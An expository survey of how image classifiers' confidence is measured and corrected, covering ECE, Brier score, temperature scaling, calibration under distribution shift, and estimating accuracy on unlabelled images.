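Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 images a probability of 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "chicken" and 0.10 for "dog". If 60 of the images show cats, 10 show chickens and 30 show dogs, the probability for the top answer is calibrated, but those for "chicken" and "dog" aren't. This matters to anyone who acts on the less likely answers, such as a doctor deciding which diseases to rule out.

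An intermediate definition takes each class separately, so 30% of the images given a 0.30 probability of "dog" should show dogs. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, applied both weaker definitions to a network that sorts CIFAR-10's ten classes, after correcting its confidence. A statistical test at the 1% level found no clear miscalibration in the top answers but firmly rejected calibration class by class. The network's probabilities were too high at every level for one class and too low for another.

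Researchers mostly use the top-answer definition because the full one is hard to check. With 1,000 classes, hardly any two images get the same list of probabilities, so there are no groups of matching images in which to count the labels.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Few images share exactly the same confidence, even for the top answer alone, so researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 15 of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many images each bin contains.

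ECE weights each bin's gap by its share of the images:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images as follows:

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.05 overconfident |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 overconfident |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.10 underconfident |

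ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.075

The classifier's mean confidence is 0.825 and its accuracy is 0.79, a difference of 0.035. This difference is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence on the last 20 images partly cancels overconfidence on the other 80.

### Defects of ECE

The same cancellation can happen inside a bin. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all 100 images fall into the upper one and the ECE drops from 0.075 to 0.035. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that equal-width bins make this more likely, because networks give most answers with high confidence, so one or two bins hold most of the images. Narrower bins reduce the cancellation, but each contains fewer images, so its accuracy estimate is noisier.

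Noise raises ECE because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in different bins can't cancel. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidences in the table would have an average ECE of about 0.047 on samples of 100 images. Its ECE would be 0.075 or more in about one sample in seven, so the example is only weak evidence of miscalibration. With samples of 10,000 images, the average would fall to about 0.005.

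This bias can also affect the choice between methods for correcting confidence. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) identified the method with the lowest ECE for each of ten networks, and the method with the lowest error under a more careful estimate of the true calibration error. The two methods were the same for only three networks. Their alternative to ECE puts equal numbers of images in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from one bin to the next. It led to the same choice as the careful estimate for seven networks.

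*V-ECE* (2026) uses separate images to learn whether confidence at each level is too high or too low. The resulting estimate is unbiased if the direction of the error is right at every level, even if its estimated size is wrong. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that every method needs some assumption to guarantee a reliable estimate of the squared version of ECE from a finite sample.

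The choice of bins matters more in some studies than in others. Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of correction methods changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), going from 20 to 50 bins hardly changed most methods' ECE and left their ranking the same. Segmentation models label every pixel, which gives far more predictions per image and probably makes the bins less noisy.

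ECE also ignores every probability except the top one and pools all the classes, and more images can't solve this. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on a separate labelled sample. On ImageNet, it cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Some of that remaining error may be small-sample bias, since each class has few images.

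### Calibration without skill

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without using the image. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 10% satisfies even the strongest definition of calibration, because each class makes up 10% of the images. Its accuracy is also 10%, the same as guessing. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) includes this classifier in a comparison on CIFAR-10, where its calibration error of zero ranked it above a ResNet that was right on 93.6% of the images.

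A classifier can also be accurate but badly calibrated. One that always picks the most likely class has the highest achievable accuracy, but if it reports 100% confidence every time, its confidence will be too high on images that could belong to more than one class.

Reporting accuracy next to ECE exposes a classifier that ignores the image, but not one that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. In the 100-image example, suppose the classifier keeps its answers but reports 79% confidence for all of them. Its accuracy is still 79% and its ECE falls to zero, but a user can no longer tell the answers that are right 90% of the time from those that are right 65% of the time. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that this trick beats the most popular correction methods on ECE and accuracy,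 the only two measures that many papers emphasise.

### The Brier score and log loss

Two other scores penalise this trick because they judge each prediction against its own label. The Brier score for one image is

Brier score = Σⱼ ([y = j] − pⱼ)²

where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Log loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability given to the correct class. Both are averaged over the test images, and lower is better. Take the earlier probabilities of 0.21 for "cat", 0.69 for "chicken" and 0.10 for "dog". If the image shows a chicken, the Brier score is 0.15 and the log loss 0.37. If it shows a dog, they are 1.33 and 2.30. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single correct class given a probability of zero makes the average infinite.

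Both are strictly proper scores, which means that a classifier gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no event with true probability q and reported probability p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q.

Over a whole test set, the average score splits into three parts. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes this as

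score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always reporting the overall frequencies. Discrimination is the improvement from separating cases with different true frequencies, and miscalibration is the penalty for attaching the wrong numbers to them. Applied to whether each top answer in the 100-image example is right, the squared-error version gives:

| Reported confidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Score | ECE |
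|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80% or 55% | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.166 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| Always 79% | 0 | 0 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0 |

The original classifier has the worse ECE but the better score, because its confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A proper score can't replace a calibration measure. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic point out that a model can score well because it is accurate rather than calibrated, and that different proper scores can rank the same models differently.

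### Overconfidence in 2017

Interest in the calibration of image classifiers grew after Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the deep networks of the time were overconfident. They compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate (72% compared with 55%) but had a higher ECE (0.165 compared with 0.049). In further experiments, ECE rose as they made networks deeper or wider, and fell as they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

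One explanation for overconfidence is that training usually minimises log loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident, and that extra confidence is often unjustified on new images. In one training run, log loss on the test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, which means the network's probabilities got worse even as it classified more images correctly.

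In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

### Correcting confidence after training

Developers can correct a trained classifier's confidence using a separate set of labelled images. Temperature scaling divides every raw score z by one number T before the softmax step:

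probability of class j = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

With T = 2, the scores behind the "chicken" example shrink from 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 to 0.50, 1.10 and 0.15, and confidence falls from 0.69 to 0.52. A temperature below 1 would raise it. The scores keep their order, so the chosen class and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes the chosen class.

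Developers usually choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled set. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is a single best value as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on that set. If it makes none, perhaps because the set is too small, the fit pushes confidence towards 100%. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

A single temperature can't correct every pattern of errors. In the 100-image example, a temperature above 1 would reduce the overconfidence at 95% and 80% but worsen the underconfidence at 55%. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It converts old probabilities into new ones using the step function that has the smallest squared error among those that never decrease. If four equally large groups, ordered from lowest to highest confidence, have accuracies of 60%, 75%, 70% and 90%, the method merges the middle two and assigns both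 72.5%. In the 100-image example, it would replace 95%, 80% and 55% with 90%, 70% and 65%.

With more than two classes, developers often fit a separate function for each class, and this can change the top answer. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.45. If the function for cats lowers 0.50 to 0.40 and the one for dogs raises 0.45 to 0.50, the answer becomes "dog". (Some versions of isotonic regression, including the one that Roschewitz and colleagues use, keep the original answer.)

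Chidambaram and Ge compared these methods on a vision transformer, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images to fit the corrections and the other 40,000 to test them:

| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 0.045 | 0.241 | Infinite |
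| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 0.051 | 0.272 | Infinite |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.14% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

Temperature scaling cut ECE by almost three-quarters without changing any predicted class. Assigning the same confidence to every prediction gave by far the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. Isotonic regression probably had too little data, with only about ten images per class to fit each function.

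It did better in Resin's study of seven networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A smoothed version improved the average Brier score on both datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Resin also re-examined a form of histogram binning that an earlier study had ranked best using calibration error alone. On CIFAR-10, it cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by 86%, but the overall score got worse, more than doubling, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

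*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration part of a proper score. In the 100-image example, perfect recalibration would lower the score only from 0.160 to 0.154. The classifier would then correctly report 65% confidence on the last 20 images, but a user still couldn't tell which seven of those answers were wrong.

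## What happens to calibration when the images shift?

When images shift, a classifier's accuracy usually falls further than its confidence. An overconfident classifier becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one can look better calibrated even though it makes more mistakes. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images doesn't prevent either effect, and it can worsen calibration on badly degraded images.

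### Results from 2019 and 2021

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on ImageNet-C and a similarly corrupted version of CIFAR-10, with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose, for every method of estimating confidence. The table gives the ECE of ResNet-50 over the 80 corrupted versions of ImageNet. The dropout method runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

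| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary images, nearly halved ECE at the lower quartile but cut it by only a fifth at the upper one. The ensemble's ECE at the upper quartile was much lower, probably because separately trained networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from its size.

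*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, two designs that don't rely on convolution, were among the best calibrated on ordinary images, and their calibration worsened more slowly as corruption increased. In most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated under severe corruption. On natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, more accurate classifiers tended to be better calibrated.

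Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on ordinary images usually doesn't predict good calibration on shifted ones, while Minderer and colleagues found that it largely does. Both results can be true because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of producing confidence from the same kind of network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. Temperature scaling can make a network look well calibrated on ordinary images without changing how it processes a blurred one, whereas a better network may handle both kinds of image better.

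Minderer and colleagues also warn that the sampling noise in ECE depends on accuracy. In a bin of 100 images, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points if the true accuracy is 90%, but 5 points if it is 50%. Since noise raises ECE, a shift that lowers accuracy can raise the measured ECE even when the true calibration error stays the same, especially on small test sets.

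### Newer classifiers start out underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer ImageNet classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer). On ordinary images, the newer ones were more accurate but worse calibrated, because their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the vision transformer's to 0.021.

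They then tested all six on 95 sets of corrupted images from ImageNet-C, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. As severity rose, every classifier became less accurate, but ECE rose only for the older classifiers and fell for the newer ones. The same split appeared on ImageNetV2, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer classifiers and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, the older classifiers' calibration became much worse, while the newer ones' ECE stayed roughly the same.

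A classifier's ECE can fall under a shift even as its accuracy drops, so a lower ECE does not by itself show that the classifier is robust. Suppose accuracy drops from 86% to 74% while mean confidence drops from 77% to 72%. Confidence is then 9 points too low on the ordinary images but only 2 points too low on the shifted ones. If every bin is underconfident on both sets of images, ECE equals the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so it falls from 0.09 to 0.02.

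Let the gap be mean confidence minus accuracy. Then

gap on shifted images = gap on ordinary images + (accuracy lost − confidence lost)

Here this gives −9 + (12 − 5) = −2. A classifier with the same losses that started 3 points overconfident would end up 10 points overconfident. Both move 7 points toward overconfidence, but ECE falls for the first classifier, which started underconfident, and rises for the second.

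The squared error used in the Brier score would show the deterioration. If the classifier in the example reported its mean confidence for every image, the squared error of that confidence would rise from about 0.13 to 0.19. Reporting accuracy next to ECE would also show it.

The newer classifiers have another advantage besides starting out underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that these classifiers moved less towards overconfidence than the older ones when the images shifted, so their confidence followed their accuracy more closely. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts.

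The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks on a set of 10,015 skin images and applied 15 kinds of corruption. ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the earlier stability came from training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, and not from the networks' design. Another possibility is that fine-tuning removed the initial underconfidence, leaving none for the shift to offset. The study can't separate these causes because it tested so few networks, and they differ in design, pretraining and training method at once.

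### When recalibration backfires

Suppose temperature scaling adds 9 points to the underconfident example classifier's mean confidence on both kinds of image:

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before correction | Gap | Confidence after correction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Shifted | 74% | 72% | −2 | 81% | +7 |

The correction makes average confidence match accuracy on ordinary images, but it also removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. On shifted images, the correction takes the classifier from 2 points underconfident to 7 points overconfident.

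Hekler and colleagues found that at the two highest severities of ImageNet-C, every correction method they tried gave EVA a higher ECE than no correction. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. Correction also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNetV2, a much milder shift. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. The ResNet and the older vision transformer benefited on both sets, as expected if they were overconfident to begin with.

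More flexible corrections didn't solve the problem. Isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves beat temperature scaling on ordinary images, but their advantage shrank as the corruption became more severe. At severity 5, temperature scaling worked better for the older vision transformer. A flexible method can fit the relation between confidence and accuracy on ordinary images more closely, but the closer fit helps little once that relation changes.

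Even so, the newer classifiers had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones, including under severe shifts. A developer who expects mostly ordinary images therefore has good reason to correct a newer classifier's confidence. If the images may be badly degraded, it is worth first comparing the corrected and uncorrected versions on a labelled sample of such images.

### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

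Developers often don't have labelled images from the place where they will use a classifier. Roschewitz and colleagues looked for calibration methods that still help without such images. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts, including new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue slides, wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings instead of photographs. Some classifiers started from random weights, and the others from large pretrained models such as DINOv2 and CLIP.

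For single classifiers, adding unrelated images when fitting the correction helped most. The researchers used the same collection of close-up texture photographs for every task, even for X-rays. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well. Temperature scaling with these photographs did at least as well under shift as a recent method designed for shifted images. That method also uses unrelated images, and once the researchers took this into account, they found no significant difference between the methods.

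The benefit probably comes from lower confidence. A texture photograph doesn't belong to any of the classes, so a correction fitted partly to such images tends to lower the classifier's confidence. This reduces overconfidence under shift but can also make the classifier underconfident on ordinary images. In several tasks, using the texture photographs substantially raised ECE on images from the training source.

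The researchers found a similar trade-off when they lowered confidence during training. They combined two techniques. Label smoothing trains the network towards a target slightly below 100% for the correct class. With C classes and a smoothing strength λ, the target is

target for the correct class = 1 − λ + λ/C

With λ = 0.05 and 17 classes, this is 95.3%. The other technique, entropy regularisation, rewards the network for spreading its probabilities more evenly. Among classifiers trained from scratch and left uncorrected, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but its ECE on ordinary images was often higher. Training techniques like these could help explain why Hekler and colleagues' newer classifiers started out underconfident, though neither study tested this. After a correction applied once training was complete, no training method was consistently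 better than the standard one.

Classifiers that started from large pretrained models remained better calibrated under shift, whichever correction the researchers used. After a further experiment, the researchers attributed this to the pretraining, not to the models' larger size. This is compatible with Minderer and colleagues' earlier finding that using 300 million pretraining images instead of 1.3 million had no consistent effect on ECE, because they measured this on ordinary ImageNet images and all the networks in that comparison had some pretraining.

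Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged random groups of three classifiers and again found better calibration under shift than for single classifiers. Unlike for single classifiers, the method that worked best for these ensembles was to correct each classifier separately before averaging, without the texture photographs. Averaging already lowers confidence when the classifiers disagree, so a correction that lowers it further may lower it too much. Correcting the ensemble after averaging improved calibration on ordinary images but worsened it under shift. This fits the pattern in the table, since fitting the final confidence to ordinary images removes any underconfidence that would have helped under shift.

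### New kinds of familiar objects

How far confidence falls also depends on what changes in the image. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers to name broad categories, such as "dog", left some subtypes out of the training images, and then tested the classifiers on those subtypes. A photograph of a missing breed is as clear as any other, and the correct answer is still "dog", but the breed is new to the classifier.

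On 25 broad categories from ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones. Its mean confidence fell less, from 93.4% to 82.3%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.025 to 0.217. Four other networks showed the same pattern.

Su and colleagues tested whether any loss of accuracy has this effect. They applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to the familiar subtypes and estimated how much confidence would fall at the severity that lowered accuracy by the same amount. The table gives the losses for ResNet-50 in percentage points.

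| Categories | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost on new subtypes | Confidence lost on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 broad ImageNet categories | about 30 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| 17 groups of animals | about 32 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| 26 groups of man-made objects | about 39 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| 25 biological orders | about 13 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Corruption lowered confidence more in every case, but confidence still fell much less than accuracy. A classifier's calibration on blurred or noisy images may therefore overstate how well it will do on unfamiliar animals. The last row is less certain than the others because only three of the 15 corruptions could be matched to such a small loss of accuracy.

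Correcting confidence on the familiar subtypes reduced the difference in ECE between familiar and new subtypes but did not remove it. The main experiments used networks trained from scratch, which probably makes the problem look worse than it would be for a typical modern classifier. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were still overconfident, but less so.

### Has the meaning of a given confidence changed?

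ECE can rise under shift for two reasons. Answers given at 90% confidence may be right less often than before, or the classifier may simply give more of its answers at levels where its confidence was always wrong. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic illustrate the second possibility with an artificial yes-or-no task in which each input is a number x:

true probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

reported probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−5x))

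At x = 0.1, the reported probability is 62% and the true probability is 52%. At x = 0.5, the reported probability is 92% and the true probability is 62%. If the inputs move from around 0.1 to around 0.5, the average error roughly triples, although a reported probability of 92% is off by 30 percentage points both before and after the move.

Their alternative measure, the conditional kernel calibration error, is meant to respond only to changes in how often each class occurs among images that receive the same prediction. Let π(p) be the actual class frequencies among images that receive the list of probabilities p, so that full calibration means π(p) = p. The measure estimates both sides of this equation as functions of p and calculates the size of the difference between them. It uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two lists are, to combine information from images with similar predictions,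 so it doesn't need bins. An earlier measure, the joint kernel calibration error, also uses kernels but compares how often each combination of prediction and label occurs, so it changes when some predictions become more common.

In the artificial task, the conditional measure stayed constant as the inputs shifted, while ECE and the joint measure varied widely. The researchers then changed the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet images from −50% to +50% in steps of 10%, and compared a ResNet with a vision transformer. The conditional measure hardly changed and favoured the transformer at every brightness, while the network favoured by the joint measure varied with brightness. The researchers could not estimate ECE for the full list of probabilities because there were 1,000 classes.

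The brightness test is weaker evidence than the artificial one. In the artificial task, the researchers knew that the relation between reported and true probabilities had stayed the same, but for the photographs they only expected it to. If darkening an image makes a classifier wrong more often at the same confidence, a good measure should rise, and one that stays flat would be flawed. Checking the measures against a large labelled set of darkened images could show whether this happens.

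If the conditional measure works as intended, it is better suited than ECE to comparing two classifiers across different sets of images, but it doesn't replace ECE. Someone who uses a classifier at night still needs to know how wrong its confidence will be on the images it receives, which depends on how often each level of confidence occurs.

### Using unlabelled images from the new source

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, start from the question of when calibration survives a shift at all. They assume covariate shift, so the images change but the probability of each label for a given image does not. Under that assumption, they prove that a stated confidence keeps its meaning exactly when

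average of P(y = j | x) over ordinary images with prediction p = the same average over shifted images with prediction p

for every class j and every list of probabilities p.

Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to two kinds of image, clear ones on which it is right 95% of the time and blurred ones on which it is right 65% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, it is right on 80% of these images, so it is calibrated at that confidence level. If the images are instead taken at night and three-quarters of them are blurred, it is right on only 72.5%. Calibration fails because the mix of images that receive 80% confidence has changed, even though the classifier and its accuracy on each kind of image have not.

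The shifted images therefore don't need to resemble the ordinary ones overall, as long as the averages match at each level of confidence. Dong and colleagues add a training penalty for differences between these averages. Their method requires images from the new source but no labels for them. The true probabilities are unknown, so a second output layer, trained on the labelled images, estimates them.

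In tests on digit collections, the largest shift was from two collections of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. There, the method reduced a small network's ECE from 0.619 to 0.215, and accuracy rose slightly. An earlier method reached 0.237, so most of that improvement was already possible. Fitting the confidence with labels for the house-number photographs gave an ECE of about 0.01, which shows how much the lack of labels limits the method. Two deeper networks started with an even higher ECE, and the method lowered it only to 0.368 and 0.384.

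The method assumes that the relation between image and label stays the same, so it can't handle a change in what the labels mean. It also assumes that the second output layer estimates the true probabilities well on the shifted images, although that layer was trained with labels on the ordinary ones. If a new background causes the same errors in both output layers, the averages could match while the confidence is still wrong.

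A method that needs no images from the new source has to assume more about what will change. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that shifts mainly alter fine detail. They remove such detail from some of the training images, much as strong JPEG compression does, so that the network relies more on shapes. Because this can make the network underconfident on ordinary images, they also remove the part of any training step that would worsen calibration on the unaltered images. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the method cut a variant of ECE by 40%. Its assumption suits noise, blur and staining differences better than a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, where background shapes change too.

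## Can confidence show how well a classifier generalises?

A classifier's confidence on unlabelled images can often predict its accuracy on them to within a few percentage points. The predictions are best for corrupted images and newly collected photographs, and poor when the images show unfamiliar kinds of object or a spurious cue suggests the wrong class. The better methods rely on how confidence changes between ordinary images and the new ones, so confidence can be useful even if it isn't calibrated on the new images.

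### Mean confidence and its change

If a classifier is calibrated, its mean confidence on new images is an estimate of its accuracy there. Under a shift, this estimate inherits any overconfidence or underconfidence. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the difference of confidences (DoC) instead:

predicted accuracy = test accuracy − (mean confidence on ordinary images − mean confidence on new images)

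DoC assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence. In the earlier example, two classifiers each fall from 86% to 74% accuracy and lose 5 points of confidence, one starting from 77% and the other from 89%.

| Classifier | Actual accuracy on new images | Mean confidence predicts | DoC predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts underconfident | 74% | 72% | 81% |
| Starts overconfident | 74% | 84% | 81% |

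DoC overestimates the accuracy of both classifiers by 7 points because it removes the initial error in confidence but not the error that the shift adds. Mean confidence does better for the underconfident classifier only because the initial underconfidence nearly cancels the overconfidence added by the shift. The same cancellation can make ECE fall under shift. For the classifiers of 2021, mean confidence usually overestimated accuracy. Guillory and colleagues report that DoC cut the error in predicted accuracy by more than 46% on several difficult test sets, including ImageNet-R.

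### Counting the images above a threshold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) predicts accuracy by counting the images above a confidence threshold instead of averaging confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of labelled images from its training source. The method finds the threshold that the classifier's confidence exceeds on 80% of those images, say 0.62. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on 65% of the new images, the method predicts an accuracy of 65% on them.

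The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. On any set of images,

accuracy = share above threshold − share wrong and above + share right and below

The prediction is exact when the last two terms are equal. The choice of threshold makes them equal on the ordinary images, and the method assumes they stay equal on the new ones. If 9% of the new images are wrong but above the threshold and 4% are right but below it, the true accuracy is 60% rather than the predicted 65%.

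Rescaling the confidences without changing the order of the images would move the threshold but not change the estimate, so a badly calibrated classifier can still give a good estimate. Garg and colleagues also tried a threshold on entropy, which is low when a classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability across many.

The table gives the average error of each method in percentage points, for DenseNet-121 networks after temperature scaling on ordinary images.

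| New images | Mean confidence | DoC | Threshold on confidence | Threshold on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 17 groups of animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 17 groups of animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 groups of man-made objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

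Temperature scaling mattered most for mean confidence, whose error on ImageNet's natural shifts was 18.1 points without it. Scaling reduced the error of the confidence threshold only from 3.9 to 2.2 points.

All the methods did badly on new subtypes, as expected from Su and colleagues' finding that confidence falls much less than accuracy on them. Labelling 100 randomly chosen new images would work far better here, estimating accuracy with an average error of at most about 4 points. On ImageNet's natural shifts, it would take about 300 labels to match the threshold on confidence.

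The threshold method can still predict accuracy when a classifier relies on some spurious cues. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple two-class model, which the cows and camels can illustrate. Suppose the classifier is always right, and highly confident, when an animal stands on its usual background, but is wrong on 40% of animals on the other background. If 5% of the ordinary images have the unusual background, the error rate is 2%. The threshold is therefore set so that 2% of the images fall below it, all with unusual backgrounds. If half of the new images have unusual backgrounds, the error rate and the share of images below the threshold both rise tenfold, to 20%, so the method correctly predicts 80% accuracy.

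This works because only the mix of backgrounds changed. If the most recognisable animals are also missing from the new images, the method can overestimate accuracy. It can also fail if a network is highly confident in its wrong answers, which the simple model rules out.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also prove that no single method can estimate the accuracy of every classifier under every kind of shift. Suppose we know the full distribution of ordinary images and labels, and the full distribution of new images without labels. This information determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images if and only if it also determines the probability of every label for every new image. It doesn't determine those probabilities without an assumption about the shift.

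The proof considers two sets of label probabilities that both fit everything we know. We can choose a classifier that, wherever the two sets differ, gives a label that is more likely under the first set than under the second. The classifier is then more accurate if the first set is the true one. But the unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so any method has to return the same estimate of its accuracy.

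Here is a small example. Suppose that all cats and half of dogs have pointed ears, and that a classifier answers "cat" for pointed ears and "dog" for floppy ones. On equal numbers of cats and dogs, it is right 75% of the time, and 75% of the images show pointed ears. In a new collection, 90% do. There are at least two possible explanations:

| What changed | Cats | Dogs with pointed ears | Dogs with floppy ears | Accuracy |
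|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cats (label shift) | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| More pointed ears, with the same chance that each is a cat's (covariate shift) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% |

If the classifier is calibrated on the ordinary images, it gives 67% confidence for pointed ears and 100% for floppy ones. Its mean confidence on the new collection is 70%, which equals its accuracy under covariate shift but is 20 points below it under label shift. More unlabelled images wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

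The result means that good estimates on one kind of shift don't guarantee good estimates on another. Estimates could still be good for the classifiers and shifts that developers usually meet.

### Agreement between models

Another approach ignores confidence and compares the answers of several networks. The simplest version trains two networks in the same way from different random starting points, then estimates the error rate as the share of new images on which they disagree. The estimate is correct when the two networks agree as often as the first one is right. The method misses errors that the networks share, such as when both label a cow on sand "camel".

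Garg and colleagues found average errors of about 6 points for this method on ImageNet's natural shifts and corruptions, and 21 to 30 points on new subtypes. The method also requires training a second network.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a more accurate way to use agreement when many networks are available. A developer can measure how often each pair of networks agrees on ordinary images and on shifted ones, without any labels. When plotting the networks' accuracy on shifted images against their test accuracy gives a straight line, plotting agreement on shifted images against agreement on ordinary ones tends to give nearly the same line. The developer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict each network's accuracy on shifted images from its test accuracy.

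Developers can check whether the agreement rates form a line before relying on the method. The match between the two lines appears to be specific to neural networks, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't present it as universal.

### Confidence and the spread of answers

A network can be highly confident while giving nearly every image the same few labels. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore combined confidence with the spread of the predicted classes. Their best measure starts from a table P with one row of probabilities for each of n images and one column for each of k classes:

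score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) · n)

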